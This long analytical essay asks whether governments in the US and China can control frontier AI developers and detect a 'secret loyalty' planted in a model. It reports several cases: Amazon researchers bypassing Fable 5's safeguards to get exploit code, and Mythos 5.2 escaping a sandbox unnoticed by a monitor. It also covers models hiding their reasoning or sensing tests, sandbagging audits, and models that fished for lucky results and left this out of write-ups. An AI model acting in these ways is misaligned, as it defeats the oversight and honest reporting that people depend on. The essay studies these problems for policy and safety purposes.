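| Condition | Nearest development by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One developer or model becomes indispensable while resisting state guidance | DeepSeek is increasingly important, but has had no public clash like Anthropic's with the Pentagon |
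| A major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack or widespread unrest | The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot, which is far less serious |
| War or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten access to computing power | American limits on chip sales, which Chinese companies partly work around |
| Evidence that American or allied developers have crossed a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms with different aims | Mythos |
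| Loss of control over computing power, for example through foreign data centers or investors | Chinese companies' own computing centers abroad, which the October draft makes easy to license |

The fourth condition may matter most, according to the essay, and it is also the closest to being met. Even if it were met, the essay predicts that officials would begin with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models, control over computing power and direct instructions. They would formally nationalize a company only if it had become both essential and unmanageable.

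The paradox of control restrains Beijing only while developers need talented people. At stage 2, AI would do most of the research, so officials could take over a company without losing much if its engineers left. They would need the models, the computers and a few people who understood both. Developers could then lose most of their leverage, however confident or anxious Beijing felt. A government that seized them before stage 2 might reach it later than its competitors.

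### Ties to the army

The Cairo Review also says there is no evidence that Chinese developers have been deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies already use models from American companies. If so, the Party-state has not yet turned its developers into arms suppliers, despite its authority over them, and Chinese founders have less access to the armed forces than American founders do.

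The gap may not be so wide. The October draft would ban exports of AI agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also reports. So either someone in China is building such agents or officials expect someone to. But the builders might be state-owned arms companies, and the draft doesn't show that DeepSeek or Alibaba is among them.

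The army has a reason to want the best models. The Strategist wrote in 2024 that Xi hoped AI would let the army skip stages of development and gain an overwhelming advantage. The army may not need a contract to get them, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have released models that anyone can download and adapt. Military engineers could use one without the developer's help or knowledge. If a Chinese company did work closely with the army, outsiders might not hear of it. Americans know a great deal about Anthropic's military work because the company argued with the Pentagon in public and then took it to court.

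The essay's claim is therefore better evidence that formal ties are weak than that the army lacks good AI. According to the essay, Beijing would probably expect private developers to cooperate with the state's priorities in practice, and Beijing's official policy on military AI gives final authority to the state. A Chinese founder who refused, as Anthropic's chief executive did, would meet the essay's first condition for harsher measures.

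### Could a founder become the most dangerous person in China?

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is the obvious person to compare with an American chief executive. In June 2026 the company raised about 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, including about 20 billion from Liang himself. Many had expected a state chip fund to lead the round. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang's investment lets him keep directing the company. The new state-backed investors may have weakened his position since then, but he is still an unusually independent founder by Chinese standards.

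Liang has weaker means of gaining power than his American counterparts. American controls on the most advanced chips have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, according to AsiaOne. DeepSeek also has several strong competitors within China, and it releases models openly, so others can use and study them. Liang has exclusive access only to what the company hasn't released yet. An American chief executive whose company keeps its best model to itself could have a larger advantage for longer.

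In principle, a secret loyalty would suit a Chinese founder better than exclusive access. If the army adapted a model it had downloaded, a hidden loyalty might come with it, even without a military contract for the founder. But anyone could examine the same model, including competitors and foreign researchers, and military engineers might remove the loyalty by retraining the model. The founder would also need a way to command systems he had never seen.

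Nothing Liang has said suggests political ambition. He told investors in May that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and nothing else, according to a person Jiang cites. That could be the goal of a scientist with no interest in politics, or an early step for someone whose ambitions depend on the technology. Fear of a government takeover, which might push an American chief executive to act, is also weaker in China. Kastner's fictional chief executive hurries because the government is about to take control. A Chinese founder has always lived with state supervision, so he has no comparable deadline, although a sudden move to seize developers could create one.

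The founder's opportunity depends on how well officials understand his company. They can keep him in the country, screen his investors and monitor his firm through its Party organization. After what happened to Jack Ma, a founder would expect them to act on suspicion alone. But if the internet regulator really learned from Anthropic that Chinese companies had been sending millions of requests to Claude, it might also miss a few engineers training a model to be loyal to their boss, which would leave far fewer traces.

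A Chinese founder would therefore probably be most dangerous at stage 2, as an American one might be, but less dangerous than the American. He would have to build a commanding lead, keep his best model private and hide his work from a state that could do without most of his staff. An American chief executive at the same stage would face fewer officials with the power to stop him.

Beijing could make the founder more dangerous by trying to control him. Under the proposal to keep the most sensitive models from the public, a company like DeepSeek would have to stop releasing its best models, so independent researchers could no longer examine them or competitors build on them. Only one company and the officials permitted to use it would then have access to the strongest AI in China.

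## Does authority over a company give control of its models?

Officials who can give a company orders may still not know what its engineers have trained its AI to do. Views on who is most dangerous differ over how much this matters. If authority over a company gives control of its models, American chief executives stop being dangerous at the handover, and Chinese founders, who have always worked under Party supervision, never become dangerous. If it doesn't, people inside the companies remain dangerous in both countries, even when the state seems to be in charge. In Kastner's scenario, for example, a government committee supervises an AI that secretly obeys the chief executive.

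### Four powers over a model

A state in full control of a model could stop it, use it, direct its training and find out whom it serves. Officials can stop a model without understanding it, as long as they can credibly threaten punishment and the company would rather obey. To use it for purposes the company dislikes, they need their own copy of the weights or a company that keeps running it for them. To direct its training, they need people who can read the company's data and code and tell whether the engineers followed instructions. To find out whom it serves, they need a way to detect a loyalty that someone has hidden in it.

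Having only some of these powers can be worse than having none. Officials who can use a model but can't tell whom it is loyal to might equip their own offices and weapons with one that is secretly loyal to a chief executive.

### The export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

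Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the findings to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. It was surprising that Amazon raised the problem, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

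Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. The administration had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and the company had then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. Even before Fable 5 came out, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls.

Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call in which it was given 90 minutes to take both models down, with no explanation of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check its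 users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for every customer. President Trump reportedly approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

Anthropic obeyed the order but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop all new releases. The company later found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the security executive Katie Moussouris, who had seen Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been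 overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a 2018 law about technologies essential to national security, and on a rule meant to keep exports away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export if the user did not receive the underlying technology or source code. In a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published on June 18, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for his technical evidence and asked who would decide whether access could return.

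Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. The legal technology company described the damage to its business as "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the lawsuit did not settle whether the order was lawful. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer of Spencer Fane, warned that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat, according to the firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

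The government relaxed the order in steps. On June 26 Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks a larger model's requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The controls ended on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Yet the president's executive order of June 2 had ruled out mandatory licensing.

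### What the order showed

The government showed that it could stop a model within hours, even on doubtful legal grounds. Other companies took notice. On June 26 another developer, which had received no public order like Anthropic's, released its newest models to only a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who those partners were.

But Lutnick's letter restricted only foreigners. Under its reported terms, an American chief executive and his American staff could have kept using both models inside the company. This made access more exclusive, because customers lost the models and people inside the company had fewer competitors for two weeks. To limit exclusive access, an order would have to cover the models a company runs for itself.

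The government had much less influence over training. Anthropic built the new classifier under pressure, but it works alongside the model and doesn't change the model's goals. Nobody has reported that officials asked for changes to Fable 5's own training.

The order also gave the government no new right to use the models. The NSA has used Mythos with Anthropic's cooperation, but the Pentagon failed to get Claude without restrictions. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Judge Lin noted in her August ruling that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic even after blacklisting it, so the Pentagon evidently still wanted something from the company that it had not obtained through its authority.

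Officials also didn't learn whom the models served. Amazon's report, which didn't come from the government's own testers, was about what a user could trick Fable 5 into doing. WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that at a July hearing in the Pentagon case, government lawyers said AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department couldn't evaluate them like hardware. The lawyers were defending a ban based on distrust, so describing AI as impossible to check helped their case. But if they were right, the Pentagon can't check the models it buys from Anthropic's competitors either.

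The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become informal regulators, because developers depend on them to train and run models. These companies could help officials notice dangerous abilities or misuse. They would find it much harder to detect a hidden loyalty, since renting out computers doesn't reveal what a customer's engineers intended.

### What China tests before registration

China already has a regular procedure for stopping a model. Since August 2023, companies have had to register a generative AI service with the internet regulator if they offer it to the public in mainland China and it could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice this covers the major chatbots. This registration is separate from the export registration that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed in October 2026.

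The company submits a safety assessment of its own service, along with its terms of use, its rules for the workers who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the application and can try out the service before the national regulator decides.

A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what the company has to test. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, such as calls to overthrow the state, ethnic discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. It must test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from this bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. People must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. Separate questions test what the model refuses to answer.

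These tests would almost certainly miss a secret loyalty. A model that secretly served its company's founder could refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre as reliably as any other model, and the founder would make sure it did. The loyalty might appear only when someone entered a secret phrase, or when the model was writing software for the army. If it affected one conversation in a million, and the examiners' questions were as likely to trigger it as any others, the chance of its appearing at least once in 1,000 questions would be about 0.1% (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000). Even if the loyalty did appear, an examiner checking for political mistakes might not recognize it.

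The tests may also reveal little about the model itself. Much of the censorship that Ryan and colleagues found in Alibaba's Qwen came from filters around the model, and a company could pass many of the questions by improving its filters.

China's 2023 rules require a company under inspection to explain where its training data came from, how workers labeled the data and how its algorithms work. Content rules also influence training directly, because developers have to produce models that avoid forbidden subjects. The Chinese state therefore has more say over training than Washington does. But the 2023 rules exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public. At stage 2, when AI does most of the research, the most important models could be exempt.

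### How American testing differs

American testers mainly ask whether a model could help someone carry out a serious attack, and whether users can get around its safeguards. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private organizations to test its safeguards for thousands of hours. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the safeguards used before the June order and those used after it. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

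After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give government testers more early access to its models and safeguards, along with computing power and technical staff to work with them. This should let officials learn more about a model than a fixed list of questions would, but the commitments are voluntary. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the country still has no trusted, standard way to evaluate leading models, so officials rely on emergency orders and private pressure. He wants Congress to create a review agency that is protected against capture by companies or politicians.

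| | Chinese registration | American pre-release testing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory for services that could influence the public | Voluntary, though companies know what happened to Anthropic |
| Main concern | Unacceptable answers | Help with attacks, and weak safeguards |
| Who tests | The company, then officials | The company, government testers and outside experts |
| Models used only inside the company | Exempt | No general duty to submit them |
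| Would it reveal a secret loyalty? | Almost certainly not | Probably not, unless testers examined the model's training too |

### How well anyone can check a model's goals

Better access would help only if testers knew how to use it. They can watch how a model behaves, read the reasoning it writes down or examine the activity inside it. Recent research has found problems with all three methods.

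Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This makes good behavior less informative, because a model with a secret loyalty could behave well whenever it thought it was being watched. The suspicion itself is not a sign of bad goals, since a model without a secret loyalty could notice a test too.

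Models also need to write down less of their reasoning. When AISI tested this with mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote out no steps and still solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. If a plot were simple enough for a model to plan without writing anything down, a monitor would have no reasoning to read.

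In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a sandbox, a simulated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so monitoring still works, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties it depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

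Interpretability research, which studies the activity inside a model, might avoid both problems because it could in principle reveal a goal that the model never acts on during a test or mentions in writing. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from trying to explain models completely, which has proved difficult, to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are promising enough for Anthropic to use in its monitoring, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defense.

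Governments also face the problem that some of the best people and tools for inspecting a model are at the company that built it. A chief executive who planted a secret loyalty could decide what the interpretability team examined, or keep the model away from it, so officials couldn't safely rely on the company's own analysis. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that companies shouldn't be allowed to make AI more capable by making it harder to examine. Such a rule would have to apply while a model is in development, because inspectors can't easily undo those design choices later.

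### Evaluators inside the companies

Two American developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

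People inside a company are more likely to discover a secret loyalty than people who see only the finished model. Depending on their access, they might notice an unexplained training run, missing records or an engineer who is afraid to talk. But six evaluators can't follow everything at a company whose AI writes most of its code, and a chief executive would know who they were. They also work for private organizations and are there only because the companies agreed to it, whereas bank examiners have legal authority. They could publish what they found, but the government would still have to act.

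No Chinese developer appears to have invited outside evaluators on similar terms. The Party branches and state-appointed directors inside Chinese companies have a comparable position but may lack the technical knowledge. Some Chinese researchers have that knowledge. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models for deception, scheming and other dangers. The laboratory could run the same tests on models that Chinese companies release openly, but it would need the companies' help or an order from the Party-state to test the ones they keep private.

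### What evidence would settle the question

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. This suggests that legal authority over a company could be very valuable for finding hidden goals if officials used it to demand weights and training data.

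AISI published less encouraging results in December 2025 from a later exercise, an "auditing game" that tested ten ways to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than one can. One team trained some models to sandbag, and another team could not reliably identify them. Sandbagging is different from a secret loyalty, but in both cases the model conceals something during tests.

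A better experiment would resemble the situation governments face. One team would plant a loyalty to a particular person in some of a developer's strongest models, knowing which detection methods government inspectors planned to use. The inspectors would then try to identify those models with only the access and expertise the state has. If they found nearly all the loyalties, wrongly flagged few other models and could repeat the result as AI improved, there would be good reason to think that the handover would end most of the danger from company leaders. If they failed even with the weights and training data, formal authority would offer little protection against a plot begun before the handover.

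Real disputes would provide evidence about the other powers. A government might order a company to change how it trains an internal model, and the company might refuse or only pretend to comply. The dispute would show whether officials could enforce the order and tell if the company had really made the change, which would be better evidence of control than another delayed release.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly shown that it can discover a serious problem inside an AI developer on its own. In June Washington acted on information from Amazon, and in September the Chinese regulator's investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot seems to have followed a report by Anthropic. Both governments moved quickly once a company alerted them. If inspectors found a serious problem themselves, that would be strong evidence for state control. Years without such a case would be ambiguous, because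 an honest company and a well-hidden plot would look the same from outside. China might also keep such a discovery secret, so Beijing could have more control than foreigners can see.

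## Does the state gain control before the decisive capabilities arrive?

Even if a handover gives the state the final say over a developer's strongest models, how much danger it removes depends on when it happens. If officials take over while AI is only helping with research, the company's leader has not yet gained much of an advantage. If they take over two stages later, he may already have gained one and used it.

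### A toy calculation

This calculation uses invented numbers, and only the pattern matters. It gives an American company leader a 1% chance of seizing power in stage 1, 4% in stage 2, 6% in stage 3 and 3% in stage 4. Once the state has control, it cuts his chance in each remaining stage to a tenth.

| When the state gains control | Leader's chance in stages 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Sum | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
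| From the start | 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.3% | 1.4% | Stage 3 |
| Before stage 2 | 1%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.3% | 2.3% | Stage 1 |
| Before stage 3 | 1%, 4%, 0.6%, 0.3% | 5.9% | Stage 2 |
| Before stage 4 | 1%, 4%, 6%, 0.3% | 11.3% | Stage 3 |

In the last three rows, the leader is most dangerous in the stage just before the handover. Moving the handover from stage 2 to stage 4 makes the summed risk about five times as large, although neither the leader nor his AI is any different. The first row is closest to China, where the Party-state had authority over developers before they built anything powerful. (Adding the chances overstates the risk a little. If each one applies only when nobody has succeeded earlier, 11.3% becomes 10.9%.)

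The handover also gives somebody else control of the models. Suppose a president's chance of seizing power without that control is 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4% in the four stages, and that having it doubles each figure. A handover before stage 2 then leaves a combined risk of 16.8%, of which the president accounts for 14.5 points. A handover before stage 4 leaves 22.8%. The earlier handover therefore lowers the combined risk by 6 points, rather than the 9 implied by the table.

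If control of the models quadrupled the president's chance, the earlier and later handover dates would give the same combined risk, 30.8%. The earlier handover would shift risk from the company to the White House without reducing the total. Whether to hurry a handover therefore depends partly on how well courts, Congress and the armed forces can restrain a president who has the models.

The calculation makes several simplifications that could change the result. It gives each stage a fixed risk regardless of its length, though a leader has less time to plot in two months than in two years. It also assumes that the handover reduces the risk from existing plots as much as the risk from new ones. In Kastner's scenario, a loyalty planted in stage 2 outlasts the government's intervention, so cutting the chief executive's later chances to a tenth would be far too large a reduction. An approaching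 handover might also push a leader to act sooner, which would raise his chance in the stage before it. The calculation also leaves out generals, as well as executives and officials who rule together.

### How quickly AI is improving

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, the nonprofit with evaluators inside Anthropic. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimate in November. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, which *AI Can Now Finish a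 Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes as about a working week. At this rate, they would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in another year.

The trend has held up under some checking. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the present rate an error that large shifts the date of any given milestone by only about four months.

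Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth came from progress through this easy range, but the leading models are now well past it. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR's November estimate does not show this slowdown yet.

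Success on these tasks may not carry over to research, where ideas can't be checked automatically. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. For the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about a year and a half. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure has been growing more slowly than the extrapolations predict, so the real delay could be longer.

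### How much of the research AI already does

Estimates from two developers help show how close stage 2 is. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to customers.

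Neither company had reached stage 2 by these measures, but both were moving toward it quickly. METR's evaluators then estimated how much faster research was going as a result. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes their conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They concluded that AI at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, and they saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

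Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate reason, which was to avoid helping other developers, but officials and legislators who rely on the published version will have trouble judging how close stage 2 is.

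A small experiment supports the idea of a large speed-up. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, which suited AI because its result could be checked automatically.

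### Forecasts for 2027, and a test that AI failed

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The first milestone would put a developer firmly in stage 2, and the second in stage 3. AI at the second milestone could also do the office work of stage 4, but governments would still have to adopt it and factories would still have to build the robots.

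If both forecasts are right, stage 2 might last only a few months, and so would the gap between the handovers in the second and third rows of the table. A government could then move from the second row to the third while it spent half a year debating a bill.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reaches a much less dramatic conclusion. Owen and Bye wrote it for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The group gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialized chips and asked them to invent a new method for training models. Human researchers had recently published a good method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved almost nothing. Newer models that probably knew the published method still failed to match it.

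Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left the repeats out of its write-up. As long as AI does this, a developer needs people to check its results, which would keep the company in stage 1 for longer. Those people might also notice signs of a secret loyalty, which would make a plot harder to hide.

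Both findings can be true. AI can double the pace of research by doing well-defined work quickly while people still choose the ideas and check the results. Epoch AI's test also covered only one problem, and the models that took it without knowledge of the answer are no longer the newest.

The forecasters' record suggests that their dates could be too early or too late. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecast dates for the automation of coding by more than a year, to mid-2028 in Kokotajlo's case. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the forecasters' dates. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that they believe had occurred by November.

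AI progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that it ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Most other forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, while company leaders had overestimated it slightly. On this evidence, a government could reasonably plan for stage 2 to begin in 2027 while preparing for that date to be wrong by a year or two.

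### How quickly each government makes rules

China's first rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The Chinese internet regulator could move this fast because it issued the rules itself, without waiting for a legislature to pass a law. At today's rate of progress, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about fivefold in the same period.

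The first American state law aimed at the most powerful models came more than three years after the same starting point. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing SB 53 in 2025. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares all three.

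| Rule | In force | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
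| Federal executive order | June 2026 | None. Companies may give the government access 30 days before release |

These laws make companies disclose more, but none gives a state the final say over a model, so none hands over control. Whistleblower protection could matter a great deal if an engineer noticed a strange training run, and an independent auditor might ask who can use the company's strongest models without monitoring. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but its law applies to companies with $500 million in annual revenue. A fine that size is small for such a company and would hardly deter a chief executive who expected to take control of the country.

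The timing of the New York and Illinois laws matters as much as what they require. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the laws will have been in force for only a few months, or perhaps a year, and the first Illinois audits will come afterward. If AI research takes as long to automate as Naam's comparison suggests, auditors could have a year or more of practice before stage 2.

Congress has passed no binding federal rules for these models, and The Cairo Review warns that companies may keep too much autonomy until a crisis forces the government into a rushed and legally improvised intervention. Washington's June order to Anthropic showed that it can intervene within hours. Control in the United States could therefore pass from companies to the federal government much faster than the state laws suggest, but by emergency order, with fewer limits on the officials who take charge. In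 the toy calculation, that might reduce the company leader's chance and multiply the president's.

Officials who wait for a clear signal may also act too late. According to the Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay, AI able to improve itself might be less than a year away, but there would probably be no single moment comparable to the first nuclear test. A developer could move from stage 1 to stage 2 over several months as the share of its research led by AI gradually rose above half, and only people inside the company would see the figure.

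China's quick start did not guarantee state control in time either, because the 2023 measures don't cover the internal models that matter most at stage 2. But the Party-state can write stricter rules without first having to establish its authority.

### How far behind China is

Each stage begins later in China than in the United States, by as long as Chinese developers lag behind American ones. If an American company entered stage 2 in September 2027 and the lag was four months, a Chinese company would follow in January 2028. The Chinese government could use the delay to study what happened in the United States and prepare rules for internal models. The lag would also give the Chinese leader's colleagues more time to insist on joint control of military AI before stage 4, when he might no longer need other people.

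Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI vary with who makes them and what they measure. In July 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap within "weeks". That same month, *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (凤凰网资讯, 2026) relayed two estimates from Bloomberg. An unnamed Anthropic executive put Claude 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese competitors, while Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped found a model-ranking site, had lowered his estimate of the gap from 6–9 months to 2–3. In September, a Mozilla report put the gap at four months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

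Test scores show a similar pattern. In June, Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% on a general ranking, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). American companies then released stronger models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by early December Kimi trailed the best of them by 11 or 12 points, and that it had taken 93 days to match an earlier American model.

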